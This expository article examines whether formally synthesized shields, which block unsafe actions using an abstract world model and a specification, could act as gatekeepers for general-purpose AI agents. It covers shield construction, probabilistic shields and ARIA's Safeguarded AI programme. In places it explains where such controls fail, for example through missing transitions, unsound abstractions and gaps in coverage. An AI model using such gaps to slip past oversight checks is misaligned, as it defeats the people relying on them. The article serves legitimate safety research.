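# Can Abstraction-Based Shields Become Gatekeepers for General-Purpose AI Agents?

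## How a shield is built and how it blocks actions

A shield is a program that checks each action an automated agent is about to take and blocks those that could lead to a forbidden state. Engineers compute it before the agent runs from a simplified model of the agent's surroundings and a formal statement of what must never happen. This computation does not depend on how the agent picks its actions, so it is the same for a hand-written controller as for a neural network with millions of parameters.

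The idea comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit to designs too complex to verify in full. The extra circuit corrects the output whenever it would break one of a few critical rules. The paper's running example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The full controller may depend on sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and proving it correct may be infeasible. A separate circuit can still easily enforce the rule that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then adapted the construction to agents that learn.

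More recent proposals for guaranteed-safe AI describe a "gatekeeper" that would similarly make a powerful general-purpose agent follow an agreed specification. Whether a shield could become such a gatekeeper depends on what is needed to build the shield.

### States, actions and models

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, October 2025) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone's state is its cell on a map grid, and its actions are moving north, east, south and west.

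The standard model of such a setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the drone reached that state. In a southwest wind, flying north from a cell near a building might take the drone to the next free cell with probability p, and into the building with probability 1 − p.

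A policy is a rule for picking actions. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. This is a problem because the learner has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them cause crashes.

An MDP is one kind of world model, a mathematical description, learned or written by hand, of how the environment responds to actions. Shields usually work on an abstraction of the MDP, a smaller model in which each state stands for many states of the original. Gatekeepers are proposed for agents that are much harder to model than a drone on a grid, such as language-model agents (language models that act by calling tools, writing code or operating a computer). These agents also observe and act in a loop, but nobody has a map of their environment comparable to the drone's grid.

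The last ingredient is the specification, the formal statement of which behaviors are acceptable. Shields mostly enforce safety properties, which are requirements whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank never holds less than one liter" is a safety property, and so is "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because any failure is evident after 30 minutes, but "the drone eventually reaches its target" is not, because no finite flight can prove that the drone will never arrive.

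### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues first turn the specification into an automaton, a machine that reads each observation and action and moves between a finite number of states, one of which means "rule broken". The automaton supplies memory, which only some rules need. A table of forbidden outputs is enough to enforce Bloem and colleagues' rule against two green lights. But their rule that the green light may not switch from one road to the other without an all-red phase in between requires memory, so its automaton has three states besides the error state: highway green, farm road green, and both red.

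Another automaton, called the abstraction, models the environment. A function maps each real state to a label (for a water tank, perhaps just "too low", "fine" or "too high"), and the automaton records which sequences of labels and actions can occur. It records only whether an event is possible, not how probable it is. The abstraction must include everything the real environment might do, and it may also include things the environment can't do.

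The algorithm then pairs every state of the first automaton with every state of the second. This produces a two-player game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks what happens next. The system wins if the play never reaches an error state. The game treats the environment, such as the wind around a drone, as an opponent so that a winning strategy works whatever the environment does.

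Solving the game means finding the states from which the system can stay safe forever. Start with the set W₀ of all states that do not themselves break the rule. Then delete, over and over, every state from which no action is sure to stay inside the current set:

Wₙ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₙ : ∃a ∀s′ ( s –a→ s′ ⇒ s′ ∈ Wₙ ) }

Here s –a→ s′ means that action a in state s can lead to s′. When a round deletes nothing, the set has reached a fixed point, W, which game theorists call the winning region. The shield permits an action in a state of W only if every possible result of that action is also in W. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) defines the same set directly, as the largest set of safe states in which each state has an action that cannot lead outside the set.

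The loop always stops if there are finitely many states, and according to the survey, a well-implemented version takes time linear in the size of the game graph. With infinitely many states, the loop may run forever, as *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) acknowledges.

A made-up example illustrates the loop. A warehouse cart has five states (parked, slow, fast, skidding and crashed) and two actions ("go" and "brake"). The floor may be wet.

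| State | "Go" can lead to | "Brake" can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | Slow | Parked |
| Slow | Slow or Fast | Parked |
| Fast | Skidding | Slow or Skidding |
| Skidding | Crashed | Skidding or Crashed |
| Crashed | Crashed | Crashed |

The only forbidden state is Crashed, so W₀ = {Parked, Slow, Fast, Skidding}. The first round removes Skidding, because both of its actions can end in a crash. Fast stays in this round, since neither of its actions leads directly to Crashed. The second round removes Fast, because "go" leads to Skidding, which is no longer in the set, and "brake" may lead there too. In the third round Slow stays, because braking is certain to park the cart, and Parked stays too. The set has not changed, so W = {Parked, Slow}.

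The finished shield permits both actions when the cart is parked and only "brake" when it is slow. It blocks "go" in the slow state even though the worst immediate result is a fast cart, which breaks no rule, and a crash is at least two moves away. A simple check for forbidden states does not account for later moves in this way. Accounting for them also makes the shield cautious. A fast cart might brake successfully, but the model does not guarantee it, so the shield never lets the cart go fast.

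### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to one liter per second flows out, and when the inlet valve is open, one to two liters per second flow in. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to reduce wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. A learning agent operates the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

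Pairing the two automata gives a game of 602 states, most of them winning. In one state near the losing ones, the shield has to disable the action "close" because the abstraction permits a course of events after it that ends in failure whatever the agent does next. The shield does this even though closing the valve might do no harm, since the water level could stay the same for a step.

The shield prevents the valve from opening when the water level is above 93 liters, and when the tank runs low it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. After each switch, the valve must stay in its new position for three seconds. While it is open, the level can rise by up to two liters per second, so opening it at 94 liters could bring the tank to 100. While it is closed, the level can fall by up to one liter per second, so closing it at 3 liters could empty the tank. The algorithm derived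 the 93 and the 4, which are not in the specification, from the flow rates and the three-second rule.

### Blocking before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses first, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The agent may also submit a ranked list of actions, in which case the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes its own only if none is safe.

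Preemptive shielding leaves the final choice with the agent, but the agent's software has to accept a list of forbidden actions, which some learning algorithms have versions that can do. Post-posed shielding works even on an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield, so it suits a system that somebody else has built. It complicates learning, though, because when the shield replaces an action, the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose. The trainer can penalize the rejected action or credit it with the reward of its replacement. In both cases the learned policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

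In the experiments, synthesizing a shield took two seconds or less for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of its training. Shielded agents earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones and often learned faster. These environments were small, though, and the researchers had an exact abstraction for the two grids.

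### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first is correctness, which means that every sequence of states and actions that the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always allows at least one action. This holds from the first step of training, however bad the agent is.

The second is minimal interference. The shield disables an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would lead to a nonzero chance of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. The shield is therefore as permissive as the abstraction allows, meaning it blocks as few safe actions as it can. But the real environment may be much safer than the worst one the abstraction allows, so the shield may still block actions that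 would have been safe, and the theorem does not limit how many.

Permissiveness has to be weighed against soundness. An abstraction or gate is sound if it never declares something safe that could become unsafe in the modelled system. Brorholt and colleagues give an example of a sound abstraction that is useless. A point circles a disc-shaped obstacle at a constant distance, so it can never hit the obstacle. But if a grid of unit squares covers the plane, the deletion loop removes every square, because each one contains some point whose path enters a square already removed. They show that a shield that is safe on the grid is always safe for the real system, but a safe system may not have any shield on the grid.

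The correctness proof assumes that the environment behaves like an MDP and that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. (Whether learning converges also depends on a further assumption, that the learner receives the shield's state along with the environment's.) The assumption about the abstraction matters most, because the game counts it as a win for the system if the environment ever does something the abstraction rules out. If a pipe bursts and the tank fills at three liters per second, a rate the abstraction rules out, the proof guarantees nothing from then on. *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (Könighofer, 2026), a lecture by one of the method's originators, calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding.

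This assumption also covers perception. One of the experiments used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent received only screen images, while the shield got the submarine's depth, its oxygen reserve and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Outside a simulator, something else has to supply those values. According to the survey, a shield can keep a vehicle out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vehicle's vision system classifies an object correctly.

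### Shields that tolerate some risk

Absolute shields become unworkable when every action carries some small risk. Sensors and motors occasionally fail, and if the model includes those failures, the deletion loop may leave no allowed actions.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore put the probabilities back. For each action a in a state, they compute val(a), the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. Let optval be the lowest such value among the available actions. The shield permits a if

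δ · val(a) ≤ optval

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 everything does. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move. But the threshold is relative: if the safest action carries a 40% risk, a setting of 0.5 lets through an action with an 80% risk.

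One test of this approach used the arcade game Pac-Man, with models of the ghosts' behavior learned from observation. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not safety, cut the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². During training on the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent's win rate was 4% without the shield and 84% with it. With three ghosts it rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it was zero either way, although scores improved. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which is too few to keep several ghosts from closing in.

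Other probabilistic shields use an absolute threshold. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within a small margin of the safest. The drone experiments in the survey suggest that accepting some risk can improve learning and performance. Wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and a zero-risk shield forced it to take the long way around a building. Shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

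The δ-rule loses the guarantee about the whole run. Each check assumes that the agent will be careful from then on, but the agent can take the same allowed risk again at the next step. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that the rule therefore puts no limit on the total risk. A shield is safe if it keeps every policy's total risk within the agreed limit, and permissive if it leaves alone every policy that already respects the limit. When the limit is zero, the classical shield is both. Macák and colleagues also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield is both, so a safe shield there must interfere with some policy that already respects the limit.

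The proof uses a risk limit of 50% and an agent that is sent at random to room 1 or room 2, with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable. A policy that takes it in both has a total risk of 100%, which is not. Suppose the agent is in room 1 and tries to take the fatal action. Whether its policy is acceptable depends on what it would have done in room 2, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only in room 1. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal action in room 2 to stay within the limit, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only there.

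Heck and colleagues go on to build shields that keep the safety guarantee and restore much of the lost freedom, but these shields must store long records of past decisions. The earlier result still means that any gatekeeper designed to accept a small overall risk will have to either stop some agents that were within the limit or let through some that exceeded it.

### What every shield needs

All of these constructions, absolute or probabilistic, need the same four inputs. The first is an abstraction, which defines the states and which real situations belong to each one. The second is a transition model, which gives the possible results of each action and, for a probabilistic shield, how likely they are. The third is a complete list of actions, because the algorithm has to try every action in every state. The fourth is a specification precise enough to be turned into an automaton or a set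 of bad states.

The shield must also have a safe alternative whenever it refuses an action. The absolute construction guarantees one, since the deletion loop keeps a state only if some action there is sure to keep the system inside the set. If the loop deletes the starting state, no shield exists, and the engineers have to weaken the specification or refine the model. If the system leaves the winning region at runtime, because the model was wrong or a tolerated risk occurred, the survey recommends a fallback fixed in advance, such as braking or landing, or else the least dangerous action available. Doing nothing is not always possible. Bloem and colleagues' hardware shield, for example, must output a signal at every clock tick and cannot halt the system while someone works out the right one.

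## What the gatekeeper proposals ask for

Engineers usually write most of a shield's inputs by hand. People who propose gatekeepers ask for much the same inputs, but for far larger systems, and they expect AI to produce most of those inputs.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grouped several such proposals under one name and one structure. They argue that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to offer similar numerical guarantees.

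### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. "Safety" here covers any important requirement, not only safety properties in the strict sense. The verifier checks the AI, or a single one of its outputs, against the world model and the specification, and produces evidence that outsiders can audit.

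The verifier must approve each output before it reaches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues call this check a "gate" and contrast it with "boxing", which limits the channels through which an AI can act, for example by cutting its internet connection. A gate leaves the channels open and inspects what goes through them. As with a shield, the AI behind the gate can remain a black box.

The framework grades the possible approaches to each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

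| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
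| 4 | Models proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognize some concepts | Automated search for failures, from the outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI composes and humans audit part by part | Automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Probability estimate that becomes exact given unlimited time |
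| 7 | – | Complete encoding of everything people might want | Level 6 plus a targeted search for the worst cases |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 plus a known margin of error after finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Upper bound that the true probability of failure never exceeds |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

The few hand-written rules in Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank shield are a level 3 specification on these scales. The deletion loop is a level 9 verifier because it proves that the probability of a violation is zero relative to the model. By contrast, a language model that compares another agent's planned actions with a written policy is a level 2 specification.

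Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifier levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees. They concede that such guarantees take a lot of specialized labor, even for simple properties of ordinary software, and respond by separating finding a proof from checking it. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies the property claimed. In the warehouse cart example, finding the set {Parked, Slow} took three rounds of deletion, but anyone who has the set can confirm with three lookups in the transition table that no permitted action leads out of it. An untrusted AI can therefore search for a certificate, as long as a trusted program checks it. A few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

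A perfect verifier still proves things only about the world model. The definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much. Since no model is certain to do this, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest counting its possible errors in the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

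(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 98% over 20 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Short deployments therefore get better guarantees, and the paper suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But the same risk accumulates over repeated approvals unless somebody corrects the model in between. The formula also gives no way to find ε, and there is little to base an estimate on in an environment nobody has modeled before.

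Human behavior is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, so they propose treating people roughly as a shield treats the wind. The model lists what a person might do, without probabilities, and the specification has to hold in every case. This leads to the same caution that kept the warehouse cart from ever going fast, because fewer actions pass as the list gets longer.

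The paper briefly describes applications that vary a lot in how much they demand. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain classes of vulnerability. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. For a household robot, the specification includes that no harm comes to humans, but the sketched world model covers home layouts, tasks and the robot's constraints, and omits people. For an AI that plans geoengineering, the world model has to cover the climate under various interventions, and the specification includes the health of the ecosystem.

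### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, set out to build a system of this kind. Its Safeguarded AI program has a budget of £59 million, and its first director was David Dalrymple, the framework's first author. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's founding "thesis", described a gatekeeper with three AI components. Each starts from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available:

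- The first helps human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and then a specification.
- The second searches for proofs that limit the probability of a violation, and outputs certificates.
- The third is a training process that turns a frontier model into a neural network that is easier to verify, for example by removing parts of it or training a smaller network to imitate it.

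The third component makes this gatekeeper different from a shield, which engineers can wrap around whatever agent they have. Dalrymple planned to train a special-purpose controller for each task, with guarantees that apply to one domain for a limited period. He hoped the general workflow for producing these controllers would become a "universal solution" for many valuable applications. General-purpose AI would help with the modeling, proving and training, but the special-purpose controller would act in the world.

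ARIA aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 6 to 9. It set level 6 as the target for AI that reasons consistently about the world model, and required level 7, 8 or 9 for the safety checks themselves. Dalrymple had at first accepted only bounds that the true risk can never exceed. He later also accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided they include an adversarial search for bad cases. A level 7 check would therefore have satisfied ARIA, although it falls short of what Dalrymple and his co-authors call a strong guarantee.

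The program had three strands, each addressing a common objection. The tooling strand addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The machine-learning strand addressed the claim that an AI with proven safety could not compete economically, and the applications strand addressed the claim that nobody would adopt such an AI even if it could compete.

By the end, Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimizing clinical trials and steering the radio beams of 5G networks. He also listed criteria for choosing a domain, two of which matter most for the comparison with general-purpose agents:

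- The domain should be "known in principle". Scientists already agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail, so the remaining difficulty is mostly that "there's just a lot of moving parts".
- It should be "predictable in principle", which means that tiny differences in the starting conditions do not swamp the forecast.

Under the other criteria, the problem had to come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, and existing methods had to provide a baseline. Unreliability had to be what keeps AI out of the field, and any biased data had to be manageable. Success had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

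An electricity grid fits Dalrymple's criteria well because engineers know its physics and operators already measure and control it. A language-model agent that answers email and negotiates with strangers fits them badly, because no scientific consensus predicts how a particular stranger will react to a message and the agent cannot observe most of what that reaction depends on. But Dalrymple meant the criteria only for early demonstrations, and some of the areas he was exploring, such as robots in human environments and long-term research planning, do not fit them easily.

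### Where shields enter the plan

Dalrymple names "probabilistic shielding" among the methods for training controllers, citing Jansen and colleagues' paper with the Pac-Man experiments and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) by Yang and colleagues. He wanted shielding mainly to make training more efficient. Training involves simulating many possible runs, and there is no point in simulating what happens after an action that the verifier would reject.

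He proposes runtime verification for checks during operation, in which the deployed system contains a verifier fast enough to work in real time. This is closer to what a shield does, except that a runtime verifier examines only the current situation instead of solving the whole game in advance. This helps when checking every possible case beforehand would take exponential computation. The verifier can also watch the sensor data for signs that the world no longer matches the model, as when a pipe bursts in the water-tank example. If verification of the main controller fails, a simpler backup policy takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

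### ARIA changes course

In April 2025, nine UK research teams began preparing applications in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a machine-learning strand, now marked as cancelled, that planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit organization to develop the "general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow".

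Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities the strand was supposed to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help. He also said he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director, and he stayed on as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis from May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tooling strand. She also writes that a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the program will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with software with mathematical proofs of its security.

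ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview page gives another reason. The applications strand was meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. That made sense as long as the riskiest models might stay off the open market, but ARIA now considers that hypothesis falsified. It has dropped its planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical systems such as power grids), although existing projects will run to completion.

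ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand before anyone had built a gatekeeper, citing the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. None of this is evidence that gatekeepers fail, but the demonstration that would have tested the idea at scale has not happened.

The same mathematics is easier to apply to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals, which offered £20 million, argues that when an attacker can only send data to a program, the attack surface is limited and engineers can in principle describe it completely. If they specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, the program has no vulnerability to such attacks. The argument leaves out tricking employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining, purely digital attacks account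 for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, so it planned to pay an independent team to attack whatever the funded teams build.

Such proofs used to require a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

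As of late November 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and their aims include containing AI agents. It wants verified components such as gateways, isolation boundaries and "policy enforcement points", which decide whether a request may go through. A verified enforcement point could work as a gate because an agent could not use a software bug to get past it, but someone would still have to write a policy that rules out the right things.

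ARIA's program still includes the original idea, but in a smaller role. Ammann describes one possible application, in areas such as energy and transport, where a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller are certified as a unit. ARIA's *Funded projects* page also lists an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents as active. The program ends in late 2027.

### Three claims about gatekeepers

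The claim that a gatekeeper can make an AI agent safe has at least three versions, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most modest claim is that a gatekeeper can work for one engineered domain, such as a water tank, a warehouse or a power grid. People designed these systems, so they know which variables matter and can list the possible actions. Shields already work in small domains of this kind, but it is uncertain how large a domain they can handle. ARIA's criteria for early demonstrations describe this case.

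A more ambitious claim is that a gate can work for an agent with a fixed set of tools. For example, a language-model agent might only be able to read files in one folder, query a database and send email. Engineers can write exact rules about these tool calls, such as that the agent may not send email outside the company after opening a confidential file. They can enforce this rule without modeling the people who receive the emails. But a permitted email could still persuade its recipient to do something harmful without breaking any rule about tool calls.

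The most ambitious claim is that a gate can work for an agent that acts anywhere, using any software and interacting with anyone it can reach. The gate would need a world model that covers how people, markets and institutions respond to the agent's actions, and a specification that defines harm in general.

Dalrymple's original plan did not depend on this last claim. He hoped the main developers would agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and thought they might if the research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Under such an agreement, a collection of gates for separate domains could have been enough. Without one, companies can sell general-purpose agents to anyone, and a gate built for power grids does not constrain an agent browsing the web.

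## From a learned world model to a finite abstraction

Gatekeeper proposals expect AI to learn or write most of the world model. Such a model is often a neural network that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. The deletion loop cannot run on such a network because the loop has to go through a finite list of states, and quantities such as speed and temperature can take infinitely many values. Engineers therefore need to derive a finite model from the learned one.

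The finite model may misrepresent the learned model, and the learned model may misrepresent the world. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) describes a shield whose safety theorem assumes that the simplified version of the learned model is sound, and that the learned model is close to the real environment with high probability.

### Four ways to get finitely many states

The most common method divides a continuous space into cells by cutting the range of each variable into intervals. One cell might contain every situation in which a cart moves at 2 to 3 meters per second and is 10 to 11 meters from a wall. Each cell becomes one abstract state. The method requires a fixed list of measurable variables, and the number of cells grows quickly as variables are added.

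Engineers can also choose a few true-or-false statements, called predicates, and group situations in which the same predicates are true into one state. For an office agent, the predicates might be "the agent has opened a confidential file" and "the draft has an outside recipient", which give four states. Predicates suit environments that have no natural grid. ProbGuard, a safety monitor for language-model agents, learns a probabilistic model over such states from recorded runs. But if nobody thought of a predicate that separates two situations, they end up in the same state even when they differ in a dangerous way.

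A third method learns an automaton from traces, which are records of past actions and observations. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with a tree with a separate state for every recorded history. An algorithm then merges two states if no recorded continuation distinguishes them. Merging lets the model generalize. If driving forward led to a crash after one history, the model predicts a crash after every history merged with that one. But when there is little data, few states can be distinguished, so the standard algorithm merges far too many. The paper therefore also requires the two states to share a sufficiently long recorded continuation.

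The fourth method uses a neural network to learn the states. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez train an encoder that turns each real situation into a short string of bits, together with a model of how these strings follow one another. Their later version, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), used 9 bits, or 512 states, for balancing a pole on a cart and 14 bits, or 16,384 states, for landing a simulated spacecraft. Some bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe", so an unsafe situation never shares a state with a safe one. The method does not learn these labels, so they must be supplied separately. It checks a simplified copy of the agent's policy, so the results do not apply to the agent's original neural network.

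### What makes an abstraction sound

An abstraction is sound if every real transition has an abstract counterpart. For cells, Brorholt and colleagues write this as

C –a→ C′ ⇔ some state s in C has a possible successor under action a that lies in C′

A single point in the cell is enough to create the arrow, which is why safety on the grid carries over to the real system. When the agent takes a permitted action in the winning region W, the model has an arrow to whichever cell the system actually enters. All arrows of a permitted action stay inside W, so that cell is also in W, and the same argument applies at the next step.

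A missing arrow makes a shield unsafe. If the warehouse model lacked the arrow from braking a fast cart to "skidding", the deletion loop would keep the fast state, and the shield would let a slow cart speed up. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the real cart would sometimes skid.

Engineers who know a system's equations can calculate where all the states in a cell might end up and add a margin. But data contain only transitions that have happened, so a model built directly from data tends to omit rare ones.

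### Why estimated models use intervals

Suppose the engineers have recorded 100 attempts to brake a fast cart, and none ended in a skid. The observed frequency of skids is zero, so a model that uses it has no arrow to "skidding". But if the true probability of a skid were 3%, 100 attempts without a skid would still occur about one time in 20, and the chance of at least one skid in the next 20 attempts would be 46%.

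An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper limit. For the cart, the probability of skidding might lie between 0 and 3%. The algorithm calculates the risk using, at every step, the probabilities within these limits that make a violation most likely. If the true probabilities lie within the limits, the real risk cannot exceed the calculated one.

Cells are a second reason to use intervals. A cart moving at 2.1 meters per second and one moving at 2.9 may be in the same cell but have different chances of stopping in time. No single probability is right for the whole cell, even if the engineers know the physics perfectly.

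In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) use intervals to build a shield for a system whose equations are unknown. They point out that earlier shields built on estimated probabilities, including the Pac-Man shield of Jansen and colleagues, have guarantees that hold for the estimated model but not necessarily for the real system.

Their method fits a Gaussian process to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction, and the margin is wider where data are sparse. The method combines it with a neural network to improve accuracy. For each cell and action, it calculates where the system could land from any point in the cell, then widens that region by the margin of error and the possible noise. This gives the limits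 on each transition probability. The algorithm then removes actions until the worst-case probability of a violation is below a chosen threshold (5% in the experiments) in every state it certifies.

Reed and Lahijanian prove that the guarantee carries over to the real system, but the proof needs several assumptions:

- The unknown dynamics are smooth, and somebody can supply a number that limits how sharply they vary.
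- Random disturbances never exceed a known size.
- The recorded transitions are independent samples from the same system that the shield will later control.

Data alone cannot establish the first assumption, because a function can always have a spike between two measured points. The second assumption is necessary for a guarantee with no time limit, because disturbances of unlimited size would sooner or later push the system out of any bounded safe region.

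In a two-dimensional test system, the shield prevented every violation in a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps each. A harder test used a realistic simulator of an Earth-observing satellite, which has to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels below a speed limit. The simulator tracks thousands of variables, but the shield used only six, including battery power and the pointing error relative to the sun. The satellite had 35 possible actions, with 125,000 recorded transitions for each. Building the abstraction took 17 hours.

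The shield certified safety for only two steps, or two minutes, ahead. Still, all 1,000 shielded satellites survived ten orbits of random actions, while all the unshielded ones failed well before the end. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm could not certify any action. They suspect that the six variables left out too much, for example by recording the wheels' speeds but not their direction of rotation. A gatekeeper is supposed to rely on what has been proved, which here was much less than what the shield achieved in simulation.

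### Learning the shield during training

Waga and colleagues build a dynamic shield without collecting a data set in advance. The shield starts with almost no information, learns an automaton from the agent's experience, and is regularly rebuilt as the automaton improves.

A shield built from a learned model needs a rule for actions the agent has not tried. The original shield construction blocks an action if the model contains no safe result for it. Early in training, that would block nearly every action, and the agent would never gather the data needed to improve the model. Waga and colleagues therefore treat untried actions as safe. Their shield blocks an action only after that action, or one the automaton treats as equivalent, has led to a bad outcome.

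The safety theorem holds once the learned automaton is a sound abstraction of the real system. This requires the agent to try every action the shield allows, and each training episode to be long enough to reach every state. The system must also be deterministic given the actions of the agent and the environment. Under these conditions the shield is safe "in the limit", but the theorem does not guarantee safety before then.

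On all seven benchmarks, dynamic shielding gave the fewest training episodes with undesired behavior. In a car-racing game, it cut them by about 77% compared with training without a shield. In a small grid world with a second robot that moved at random, the average number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the trained controller avoided undesired behavior in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for one trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had also blocked some useful exploration.

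This is a reasonable trade when a crash ends only one episode of a game. It does not work for harms that must not happen even once, because the shield may be unable to block such a harm until it, or something the automaton treats as equivalent, has occurred.

### How errors add up

Even a good learned model is slightly wrong at each step, and these errors accumulate. The usual measure of the error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If an action leads to a skid 3% of the time, the model predicts 2%, and "slow" is the only other outcome, the total variation is 0.01.

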